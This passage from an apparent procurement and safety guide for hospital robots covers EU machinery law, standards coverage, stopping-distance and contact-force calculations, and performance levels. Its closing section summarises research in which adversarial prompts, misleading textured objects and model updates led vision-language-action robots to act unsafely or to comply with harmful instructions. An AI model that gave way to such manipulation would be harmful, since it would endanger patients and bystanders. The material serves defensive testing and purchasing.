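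The same question affects whether a notified body has to examine the robot. Annex I requires this for machine learning that ensures safety functions and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the regulation does not define. A developer whose model stays fixed after training may argue that nothing evolves, and assess the robot without a notified body. When a notified body has to examine a learned system built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system, so the certificate may not cover the rest of the robot.

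Annex III of the European Union's regulation contains the safety requirements, and a hospital can use several directly. Section 1.1.2(e) requires a design that lets the user test the safety functions, where applicable. The developer must also supply any special equipment for these tests and, where appropriate, a description of the procedure. For the hospital robot, that could mean a cylinder as thick as a child's shin and a page explaining where to place it in front of the scanner each morning. If the robot arrives without such equipment or instructions, the hospital should ask for them.

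Under section 1.1.9, the robot must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely and make this information easy to access at all times. It must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to its configuration. A hospital technician should therefore be able to read the scanner's software version on a screen and compare it with the test report. But a developer that considers the VLA irrelevant to safety could leave its version off that screen, so the hospital also needs the full inventory.

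Section 1.2.1 requires control systems that can withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". It does not specify a test, and the developer decides what is foreseeable. The hospital should therefore send its list of people who might interfere with the robot and ask which of them the developer considered.

The section also requires logs but gives the operator no right to see them. The developer must enable a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software for five years after each upload. For robots with self-evolving behaviour, it must also enable the recording of data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, which must be kept for one year. Both sets of records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The family in Xiangyang, who asked in vain for the robot's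 logs, would have had no right to them under this provision either. A developer might even cite the word "exclusively" as a reason to refuse. The contract should therefore require a separate operational log of commands, speeds, detections and stops that the hospital can read.

Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that alerts a person to dangerous situations and lets them stop the robot remotely, restart it or move it to a safe position. The robot must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. According to the hospital's table, nobody supervises the robot at night, so either someone on the night shift supervises it or it stays in its dock.

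The hospital can also take on the developer's legal duties without meaning to. Under Article 18 of the European Union's regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices involving changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If the hospital's workshop bolts a tall medicine cabinet onto the robot and then needs ballast to stop it tipping over, the hospital may have to assess the modified robot and declare its conformity.

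For some time after January 2027, hospitals will still encounter robots that follow the older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. Dealers may keep selling a robot that its developer lawfully placed on the EU market before then, and type-examination certificates under the directive remain valid until they expire. The declaration of conformity shows which of the two laws the developer applied.

### Who may read the file

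The technical file is meant for market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product safety law. Under the European Union's regulation, the developer must keep it available to them for at least ten years. On a reasoned request, they can also obtain the source code of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. The regulation gives a buyer no such right. When a notified body has examined a robot, its evaluation report would be especially valuable because it records what an outsider checked and found. But under Annex VII, the notified body needs the manufacturer's agreement to release any part of it, except to meet its obligations to the authorities.

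| Document | What an EU buyer gets from January 2027 | What to ask for in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, with residual risks | Supplied with the robot | A copy before signing |
| Declaration of conformity | Supplied, or a link to it | The declaration for this exact model |
| Risk assessment | No right to see it | Access to the parts on the hospital's hazards |
| Test reports | No general right to see them | Full reports, including failures, for the deployed configuration |
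| Notified body's certificate, if any | A reference in the declaration | A copy with annexes, conditions and later additions |
| Notified body's evaluation report, if any | Only with the developer's agreement | Written consent to its release |
| Software inventory | Identification of software needed for safe operation | All software, model weights and settings, with hashes |
| Logs | For authorities only | Operational logs on request, and promptly after any incident |
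| Safety case | No duty to write one | Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters for the worst hazards |

Developers can have good reasons to hesitate. A risk assessment may reveal to competitors how the safety layer works, and a list of successful attacks would help the next attacker. But the hospital rarely needs source code or training data. Its staff could read the file at the developer's office under a confidentiality agreement, or it could pay an independent assessor to read it and report on the gaps. The purchase contract should include the right to this review and terms on later updates. A refusal does not show that the robot is dangerous, but it leaves the developer's claims unsupported, and the hospital should not rely on unsupported claims when buying a robot that could break someone's hip.

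### The AI Act and the wait until 2028

Until July 2026, AI with a safety function in machinery was also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. That changed on 27 July, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For products in Section A, developers must meet the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI directly, including risk management, control of the training data, logging and human oversight. Section B products are exempt from nearly all of those duties, but the law on the product itself must supply equivalents. The European Commission must therefore add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, developers can use the standards for the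 AI Act to show that their high-risk systems conform.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) set out its objections in Social Europe in August 2026, using the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicated paperwork, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. It says standards cannot fill the gap because they set out how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. It also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as the forklift's brake.

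According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks in Europe, lawmakers want to reorganise the obligations and spare manufacturers two separate assessments, and the existing health and safety requirements remain fully applicable in the meantime (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). EUROGIP concedes that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

The reply is correct but incomplete. A developer whose robot fails to detect people cannot escape the Machinery Regulation by arguing that the detection is learned. The wait is also less of a loss than the ETUC's phrase "two-year limbo" suggests, because the same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for other regulated products to 2 August 2028 as well. But the forklift example shows that operators lack information. Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to give the organisations that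 use high-risk AI its tested accuracy and known limitations, and the Machinery Regulation has no equally specific requirement. The provisions that the Commission must reflect by 2028 include Article 13 but not Article 26, which sets duties for the organisations using such systems.

Even the new rules may not cover the hospital's VLA. Under the European Union's Omnibus, AI inside a product counts as high-risk when it is a safety component and the product requires a third-party assessment. If the developer is allowed to assess the robot without a third party, or can show that the VLA has no safety function, the 2028 requirements might never apply to it. The hospital would do better to ask for accuracy figures and known limitations in the contract now.

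### Which standard covers which place

Developers usually show that they meet the law by following standards. In the EU, a machine that conforms to a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. The presumption applies only within the standard's scope, so the hospital has to know which robots and places each standard is for.

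| Standard | Robots and places it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their integration; not service robots in places open to the public | Published in 2025 |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06 | Industrial robots; the American version of ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks; not robots that have to balance | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that have to balance, including humanoids, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
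| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots in the 2014 edition; service robots more generally in the draft revision | Published in 2014; draft revision in 2024, so check which edition a certificate names |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Published |

The row for ISO 25785-1 is included because the other standards did not fully cover humanoids. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that need active control to stay upright, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. A company with a humanoid in its warehouse therefore had no ISO safety standard written for that use.

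The new standard will fill only part of the gap. According to ISO, the draft excludes robots in non-industrial environments and robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person. A humanoid steered by handset at a show would be excluded for both reasons. The draft also does not cover hazards related to specific hygiene requirements, which many hospital departments have. A second part will cover fitting these robots to particular applications. A committee draft can still change considerably, so "designed in line with ISO 25785-1" in a brochure describes the developer's intentions, and the hospital should ask which draft it refers to.

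In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety but has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machinery and the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. R15.06 is a voluntary industry standard, although OSHA can refer to such standards when it argues that an employer should have recognised a hazard. These duties protect employees, not visitors in a lobby, and OSHA does not approve robots before they go on sale. An American hospital therefore depends on its contract even more than a European one does, and could ask for evidence that a robot working among the public conforms to UL 3300.

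China's 2026 plan for standards in this field was a draft. Such a plan lists standards that committees intend to write, so citing it does not show that a robot conforms to any standard.

### How a valid certificate can miss the lobby

Suppose the hospital wants to extend the robot's route into its public lobby, and the developer sends two genuine, current certificates. One certifies that the arm conforms to ISO 10218-1 (2025), and the other is an EU type-examination certificate for the safety scanner.

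The arm's certificate covers industrial use only, so the assessment behind it did not have to consider a visitor in a lobby leaning over the arm from a wheelchair. The scanner's certificate covers only the scanner as a component. It can show that the scanner detects an object of a certain size at a certain distance, but it does not cover the size of the stop zone that the integrator chose, the brakes, or anything above the plane being scanned.

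The developer might then offer a certificate for the whole robot under ISO 13482, which does cover service robots. This is much better evidence, but it still might not cover use in the lobby. The certificate might name software version 4.1 when the robot runs 4.3, or it might assume use in office corridors, among adults, at 300 lux or more. Under the European Union's regulation, a manufacturer must tell the notified body about any change to an approved type that may affect its conformity, and such changes need an addition to the original certificate. The hospital should ask for these additions whenever a type-examination certificate covers an earlier version of the robot.

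A humanoid's certificate could cover it in one part of a building but not in another. Suppose ISO 25785-1 is finished in its present form, and the hospital buys a humanoid certified to it to move crates in a locked storeroom. The hospital then has the same robot, running the same software, greet visitors in the lobby. Under ISO's definition, the storeroom is an industrial environment because the public has no access. The lobby is not one during visiting hours, so the certificate does not cover the robot there. The hospital could perhaps argue that the lobby qualifies at 3 a.m., with the doors locked and only staff inside. Its case would be much weaker at noon with half the lobby roped off, since a cordon in Shaanxi did not keep a boy out of reach of a robot's arm.

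The hospital can ask the certification body in writing whether the certificate covers this robot, with this software, in a lobby where children and people with walking frames pass within a metre of it. If the answer is no, the certificate is still good evidence for what it does cover, such as the scanner's response time, but the hospital needs physical tests that cover the arm, the brakes and the people in the lobby.

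## Tests of stopping, separation and contact force

In these tests, the tester commands the worst movement the robot can make, such as driving at a dummy at full speed, instead of letting the VLA choose. The tester then checks whether the safety layer stops the robot in time or keeps the force of impact within a limit. A good result holds whatever the VLA does, as long as the safety layer's own sensors receive true signals, which an attacker with a laser may prevent.

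A robot can protect people by stopping before anyone touches it (speed and separation monitoring) or by moving so gently that a touch does no harm (power and force limiting). The hospital needs evidence of both, because the scanner can't detect a visitor who is still behind a door.

### How far away the robot must start to stop

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work close to people, gives a formula for the protective separation distance, S. If a person comes closer than S, the robot must begin to stop, or it may still be moving when they make contact. ISO wrote the specification for factories, but the same physics applies to robots in other places, such as corridors.

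S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- v_h is the speed of the person towards the robot. If the robot does not measure it, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the standard value as 1.6 m/s.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person enters the sensor's field until the brakes take hold.
- T_s is the stopping time, from then until the robot is at rest.
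- v_r is the speed of the robot towards the person.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or foot can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Suppose the developer's test report describes better brakes than the hospital assumed when it wrote its collision criterion, with a reaction time of 0.2 s, a stopping time of 0.5 s and a stopping distance of 0.25 m, and that the last three terms add up to 0.3 m. Then:

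S = 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) + 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 1.87 m

The scanner's stop zone must therefore reach at least 1.87 m ahead of the robot. The visitor's own walking accounts for 1.12 m of this. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) applied the formula to an industrial arm moving at 1 m/s and found a required distance of 1.17 m. The person covered 0.85 m of that, an even larger share.

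The visitor and the robot both keep moving while the robot reacts, so another 0.3 s of reaction time raises S by 0.78 m to 2.65 m. The visitor covers 0.48 m of that increase and the robot 0.30 m. A software update that filters out false alarms could cause such a delay even if the brakes are unchanged, and the old stop zone would then be too short.

Under the hospital's original assumptions about the brakes, the 3 m it asked for was slightly too short. The formula gives an S of 3.2 m, because the hospital had used a walking speed of 1.4 m/s and left out the last three terms. With the better brakes, S falls to 1.87 m on a dry floor. If damp vinyl halves the brakes' effect, S rises to 2.92 m, which is only just under 3 m.

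The hospital can check some of the developer's figures against each other. A robot that brakes steadily travels half as far as it would at full speed in the same time, so S_s should be about ½ × v_r × T_s, which is 0.25 m for this robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* includes an example that fails this check. It lists an arm with a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 0.05 m. With steady braking, the arm would need 0.25 m to stop. These figures are user-configurable settings and probably never described a single stop. In a test report, speed, time and distance should come from the same run.

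The passage beside the beds is only 1.6 m wide, so a robot with a 1.87 m stop zone would stand still there whenever anyone was near. Svarny and colleagues tried a compromise in which a robot arm slowed from 1 m/s to 0.42 m/s when a person crossed a first threshold and stopped only at a second, closer one. The arm finished its task sooner than when it always stopped at the longer distance. If the hospital robot slows to 0.25 m/s near people, the stop distance S falls to about 0.9 m.

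Some research systems calculate every position that the robot and the person could reach before the robot stops. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), these systems can keep a robot working with someone about 0.2 m away. But they must measure the person's pose continuously, which a scanner that sweeps one plane near the floor cannot do.

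### What a contact may do to a person

Sometimes the robot will touch someone anyway. A contact is transient if the person can move away from it, as when the robot bumps a visitor in an open corridor. It is quasi-static if the robot clamps the person against a wall, bed or other object. Clamping is more dangerous because the force can last and the body can't recoil.

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces a limit of 140 N for sustained contact, about the weight of 14 kg. The limit is twice as high for a brief impact, so *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses limits of 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that.

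To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a mass behind a spring. It gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a spring constant, k, of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. When the robot hits a person who is free to move, the two end up moving together, and the energy ½μv² goes into compressing the spring. Here v is their relative speed and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the masses of the robot and the body part:

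μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R) = 1 / (1/40 + 1/120) = 30 kg

A spring that pushes back with force F has stored F²/2k of energy. Setting the two energies equal gives v = F/√(μk). For the hospital robot, √(30 × 25,000) is 866, so a blunt part of it may hit an adult's chest at no more than 280/866 = 0.32 m/s. At the robot's full speed of 1.0 m/s, the predicted force is 866 N, about three times the 280 N limit.

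The pressure limit can be stricter than the force limit. Svarny and colleagues use a limit of 240 N/cm² for a transient blow to the chest and assume a contact area of 1 cm². A corner of that size on the hospital robot would lower the permitted speed to 0.28 m/s.

| Contact between the 120 kg robot and an adult's chest | Limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Person free to move, blunt surface | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
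| Person free to move, corner of 1 cm² | 240 N/cm² | 0.28 m/s |
| Person against a wall, first half-second | 280 N | 0.16 m/s |
| Person against a wall, afterwards | 140 N | Depends on how hard the motors keep pushing |

The third row is lower because a person against a wall can't be pushed back, so the chest absorbs all of the robot's energy and μ becomes the full 120 kg. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of these constraints, also describes a stricter rule for possible clamping that uses the lower limit from the start. For this robot, that rule would halve the speed again, to 0.08 m/s.

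The hospital had considered a speed of 0.3 m/s at doorways, where someone might step out half a metre ahead. By these numbers, a blunt front panel at that speed stays within the force limit, but a corner exceeds the pressure limit, and both fail if there is a wall behind the visitor. The developer could round the corners, or the hospital could lower the speed to 0.15 m/s. Contact could still exceed the limits after either change, because v is the relative speed. If the robot moves at 0.3 m/s and the visitor steps towards it at 0.5 m/s, the model predicts almost 700 N.

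The arm needs a separate calculation. For an arm on a fixed base, the effective mass in the specification is half the mass of the moving parts plus the mass of whatever the arm holds. If the moving parts weigh 20 kg and the box 5 kg, the effective mass is 15 kg and the permitted speed is 0.54 m/s. But if the robot drives with its arm stretched out in front, much of the base's mass may add to an impact at the hand, and a limit calculated for the arm alone no longer applies. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* found that the constant mass in the specification generally gives lower speed limits than a calculation based on the arm's actual pose and direction. A developer that uses the pose-based calculation can justify a faster arm, but only for the poses it calculated.

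### Measuring a contact

The calculation is an estimate, so a tester has to measure an actual impact. The tester typically puts a force sensor behind a spring with the stiffness of the body region, covers both with a soft pad in place of skin and flesh, and lays pressure-sensitive film on top. The robot then runs into the device at full speed with its heaviest load. The sensor records force over time, which shows the first peak and whether the robot keeps pushing, and the film shows where the pressure was concentrated. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that only the 2025 edition makes such measurements mandatory for applications that rely on contact limits.

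Measurement matters because the formula can set the permitted speed too low or too high. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* compared the formula with measured collisions of two industrial arms. For one arm at one position, the formula allowed 0.26 m/s, while the measured safe speeds ranged from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s depending on the padding and how the arm stopped. For the other arm at one position, the formula allowed 0.16 m/s, while the measured safe speeds ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 m/s. The formula was mostly cautious, sometimes very cautious, but slightly too generous for one or two set-ups.

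In the hospital's table, the trapping test requires the robot to stop pushing after contact, and the force curve shows whether it does. With a full load, the robot weighs 150 kg and needs about 75 N to hold itself on the ramp to the old wing, plus some more for friction. The developer could therefore probably cap the wheels' pushing force below 140 N without making the robot useless. If the curve levels off at 300 N, no such cap was set.

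### Why the limits may not protect patients

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that the specification's limits are based on pain sensitivity thresholds. Most healthy adults feel pain well before they are injured, so the limits leave them a margin. This margin may explain why the collision tests with child dummies that Salvini and colleagues cite found a low probability of injury at up to 1.66 m/s, five times the speed that the chest calculation allows.

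A frail patient may have no such margin. Someone with brittle bones or a breastbone still healing from heart surgery could be injured by a force that a healthy adult would find merely unpleasant, and a sedated patient may not feel the pain in time to pull away. The model also covers only the blow itself. A 200 N push is within the limit for transient contact with the chest, but it could easily knock over a person using a walking frame, and the fall could injure them.

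Children differ from adults in size as well as strength. The model's effective mass for the chest, 40 kg, is about twice the weight of a whole six-year-old. Using 20 kg instead raises the permitted speed to 0.43 m/s, because the robot pushes a lighter body away more easily, but this result isn't valid for a child because the formula still uses an adult's pain threshold and chest stiffness. A child's head is also at the height of an adult's waist or chest, and Svarny and colleagues read the specification as forbidding any contact between a moving robot and the head. The permitted contact speed for a child in front of the robot may therefore be zero, and the hospital has to rely on the robot stopping before it touches the child.

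The hospital could ask the developer for injury data on older people and children. If none exists, it can treat the adult limits as a minimum requirement, keep the robot well below them, and send it through corridors with many frail patients only during hours when a porter can walk beside it.

### What a performance level promises

A robot that stopped in every test may still have a brake that fails next year. A performance level (PL) is a rating of how reliably a safety function works over time, from PL a, the weakest, to PL e. For PL d, the function must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and for PL e, fewer than one per ten million.

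According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires PL d for any robot whose moving parts weigh more than 10 kg or which exceeds 50 N or 0.25 m/s. Robots within all three limits need only PL b. The standard does not cover robots among the public, but it would be odd to accept a lower level for patients than for factory workers.

The hospital robot drives 12 hours a day, or 4,380 hours a year. At the weak end of PL d, its stop function would fail dangerously about once in 228 years. At the same rate, a fleet of 500 robots working these hours could have about two dangerous failures a year. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) discusses the problem of keeping whole fleets safe. A dangerous failure means that the robot would not stop if somebody stepped out, not that anyone has been injured. If staff test the scanner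 every morning with the shin-sized cylinder, they should find the fault soon.

The rating applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the brakes. If the scanner fails dangerously 3 times in ten million hours, the safety controller twice and the brakes 6 times, each component alone meets PL d. Together they fail 11 times, so the stop function as a whole does not meet PL d. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* notes that an earlier Digit had a safety controller that provided functions at PL d. A buyer would still need to know which functions those were, and whether stopping for a person was one of them.

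PL d describes the reliability of the safety electronics, so it does not mean that the robot detects 999,999 out of a million people. If the integrator set a stop zone too short, reliable electronics will not correct it. Only the separation and contact tests can find such errors in the design or settings.

### Why a balancing robot cannot simply switch off

Cutting the power is a reasonable last resort for the hospital's wheeled robot if the brakes engage automatically and someone can release them. A humanoid falls when it loses power, because its motors keep it upright by making constant small corrections. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* points out that such a robot, which can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kg), will fall wherever it is standing. If the centre of mass of a 68 kg robot drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 530 joules, nearly nine times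 the energy of the hospital robot at full speed.

The separation formula has no term for a robot's fall and is based on the assumption that a stopped robot is harmless. However, a humanoid 1.7 m tall can fall after it stops walking and hit anything within roughly 1.7 m of its feet. A site that uses a humanoid needs to add the reach of a fall to the distance it keeps people away, or see evidence that the robot reaches a stable posture first.

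Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately, a category 1 stop uses it to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it, and a category 2 stop leaves it on. Digit's controlled stop is category 1, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This is the right choice, but it means the robot needs working motors, software and a charged battery to stop safely. A test with a full battery and no faults does not show what happens when the battery runs out or when the motors or software fail.

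Agility Robotics unveiled the next version, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026. The company announced that the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Pearl, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, 2026). In the promotional video, Digit drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. The robot also gives visual and sound signals before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

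Kneeling is a sensible response because a robot that is already low has less far to fall if something else goes wrong. But the person keeps walking while the robot kneels. If a robot took 2 seconds to kneel instead of 0.5 seconds to stand still, the separation distance would grow by 2.4 m. Operators should ask for the time from detection until the robot is stable on the floor, and for the smallest distance at which someone can appear from behind a corner without reaching the robot before it is stable.

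There is little public evidence so far. The video shows an approach that the company chose. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but Koetsier expects Digit 5 to ship only in 2027, and hours that earlier models spent behind barriers are hardly evidence of how a new robot responds to people without barriers. Koetsier also describes a partnership with FORT Robotics, which will supply a handheld stop device and systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. A sensor on the wall could detect a person before they turn the corner, but it could also lose its connection. An earlier Digit fell over when that happened, so an operator should ask to see someone unplug the sensor during a test.

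ISO's standard for balancing robots will presumably settle some of these questions. Work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Until it is published, developers will largely choose their own fall tests. Operators should at least ask them to test a push while the robot is carrying a load, a flat battery, and a lost connection halfway through kneeling, and to record where the robot's body lands each time.

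### Whether learned perception may carry a safety function

Digit 5 relies on AI to detect people, which some engineers think no robot should do. Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today that nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe, and that the layer that stops the robot must follow defined logic that someone can verify. Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale. Vecna makes warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as does Digit's maker, Agility, on the other side.

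A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the hospital robot meets 40 people an hour and a learned detector overlooks one in 10,000. It then misses somebody every 250 hours, or about every three weeks. To miss someone only once in a million hours, the rate that PL d allows for dangerous failures, it could overlook no more than one person in 40 million. Not everyone it misses will be in the robot's way, but the gap is very large. Such misses can arise from how a detector is set up. The camera system that Svarny and colleagues built in 2019 discarded any detection with a confidence below 0.6, because many of those were false alarms. The researchers chose this threshold by running the detector on a scene with nobody in it. That test measures how many false alarms the threshold removes, but not how many real people. They said the system was not safety-rated, and detectors have improved since.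 Even so, a developer of a current robot should be able to say how it set its threshold.

The other side answers that a conventional safety layer misses whole classes of danger. The hospital robot could hand a patient the wrong medicine and still pass every physical test, because it moved slowly, touched nobody too hard and kept its stop zone clear. Kim and colleagues call this a failure of decision safety, as opposed to action safety, and give the example of a robot putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Bearman's own article describes a real case from 2018, when a robot in a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. He writes that the robot did what its designers intended, that nobody had considered what it was carrying, and that a site-specific risk assessment would have caught the problem. He may be right, but the case also shows that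 a safety layer can work as designed and still fail to protect people.

Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade conference that mobile robots stay safe by avoiding contact, whereas humanoids are meant to touch things (Tech Briefs, 2025). This creates a practical difficulty, because a simple scanner can't tell a crate from a crouching worker. A robot that has to approach one and avoid the other needs a way to tell them apart, and learned perception is the obvious candidate.

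The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kim and colleagues don't want to rely on the learned model to prevent collisions either. They propose one gate that checks plans for dangers that depend on meaning, and a separate gate that can't be bypassed and enforces physical limits on every movement. They also accept that language models used as judges can hallucinate and that attackers can manipulate them. The two sides still disagree about whether a learned detector may be the only thing that stops a robot from hitting somebody.

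The hospital robot should not rely on a learned detector for safety wherever an alternative exists. A detector can still add protection without reducing any if it is allowed to slow or stop the robot but never to shrink the scanner's stop zone or cancel a stop. If it then misses someone, the scanner still works as before. False alarms could leave the robot standing in front of a fire door, so the exit tests need to run with the detector switched on. Many dangers that depend on meaning also have a conventional solution once somebody has thought of them. For example, the lock in the hospital's table opens only if label, ward and badge match, a check that requires no medical knowledge.

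The arm is harder to make safe, because only the VLA keeps it away from people's faces. The developer could keep the arm folded while the robot drives and move it only while a nurse holds down a button, or it could fit a safety-rated sensor that covers the space around the arm. If it relies on learned detection alone, the hospital should demand much more evidence than for the scanner. Agility Robotics itself names two suitable requirements: measured performance, including how the system detects its own failures, and monitoring after delivery to catch new conditions and gradual decline. A developer that agrees with these requirements should be willing to show the hospital its measurements.

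### What a usable test report states

Hartmann and colleagues list what the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires in the instruction handbook: the performance level, response time and settings of each safety function, the stopping distances, and the masses, contact areas and limits behind any permitted contact. The hospital can ask for the same, along with a checksum of the safety settings to compare with the delivered robot's. For each test, the report also needs to state:

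- The load. With 30 kg on board, the hospital robot weighs 150 kg. If the brakes exert the same force as before, S rises from 1.87 m to 2.13 m.
- The speed that the tester measured just before braking, as opposed to the speed on the settings page. A robot that is 10% too fast needs 21% more distance to brake.
- The floor, including its material, slope and wetness, and the condition of the wheels.
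- The state of the battery. Some robots use their motors to brake, and a humanoid needs enough charge to kneel.
- The worst case, and why the tester considered it the worst. For the arm this might be full stretch with the heaviest box while the base is turning, and for the scanner a dark trouser leg entering from the side.
- The raw results of every run.

Using the average stopping distance can make the stop zone too short. Suppose five stops from 1.0 m/s took 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.41 m. The average, 0.27 m, gives a separation distance of about 1.95 m, while the longest stop gives 2.54 m. If the integrator uses the average and sets the stop zone at 2 m, a visitor could walk into a moving robot on one run in five. The hospital should use the longest stop and ask what happened on that run. A wheel may have crossed a damp patch, which could happen again because the hospital mops its corridors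 every night.

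## Testing the deployed model against adversarial inputs

The hospital robot's scanner does not cover the arm, so nothing overrides the VLA if it swings the arm at a visitor's face or holds out scissors to a confused patient. Physical tests of the safety layer do not show what the VLA will do with the arm. The hospital therefore needs to know how easily a person, or an object left lying about, can make the VLA do such things.

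In an adversarial input test, a tester tries to make the model act wrongly by choosing instructions, printed text, patterns or objects, and records how often this works. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these inputs exploit different parts of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Misleading patterns enter through the visual encoder, which turns camera images into numbers. The language model that combines those numbers with the instruction has the known weaknesses of chatbots, such as a tendency to comply with cleverly worded harmful requests. Lasers and other interference with the sensors need separate tests.

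### Testing the version that will run on site

A model's behaviour can change a great deal from one version to the next. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed hazardous objects in simulated scenes and recorded whether robot arms hit, grasped or misused them. The models tested included OpenVLA, a free VLA from 2024, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of it. The improved version completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 76.5%, but the researchers' success rate at making it behave unsafely also rose, from 64.9% to 90.5%. A buyer who installed this update and relied on the old test report would underestimate the danger.

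In *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of medical devices for a table with one line per tested version, giving the date, the version number and all changes since the previous version. The last line is the version in the released product. That line should also list any differences between the released version and the one the maker tested, and assess how they could affect safety and effectiveness. The guidance isn't binding, and a robot that carries linen is probably not a medical device, but the hospital can write the same requirements into its contract.

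The FDA also asks for a regression analysis, a written review of what a change could affect, to determine which earlier tests to repeat. With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to the map display cannot affect the brakes. Retraining a VLA may alter millions of weights at once, so engineers cannot isolate the effects of the change in this way. The sensible default after retraining is to repeat every test that involves the VLA.

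The hospital robot's developer tested version 4.1 but delivered version 4.3. It lists four changes between them: it fine-tuned the VLA, compressed its weights, replaced the camera on the arm, and reworded the standing prompt (the text the model receives with every request). Each of these changes can invalidate earlier results.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples such as hospital handovers, does not reliably make a model safer, even when the examples come from the right field. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medical language models with the general models they came from. Only seven of the 14 medical versions went along with fewer harmful instructions to a hospital robot. A brochure's claim that a model is "adapted for healthcare" is therefore not evidence of safety.

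Compression stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. This slightly alters the model's calculations, which can change the robot's movement where the model was already close to producing a different one. Compression can also make the robot look safer than it is, because a pattern crafted against the full model may fail against the compressed one, even though a new pattern made for the compressed model would succeed.

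A new camera changes which objects can influence the robot. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a small ball with a misleading texture in the workspace of a simulated two-armed robot. The ball lowered the robot's success rate by 12 to 15 percentage points when only the overhead camera could see it, and by 16 to 21 points when only the wrist cameras could.

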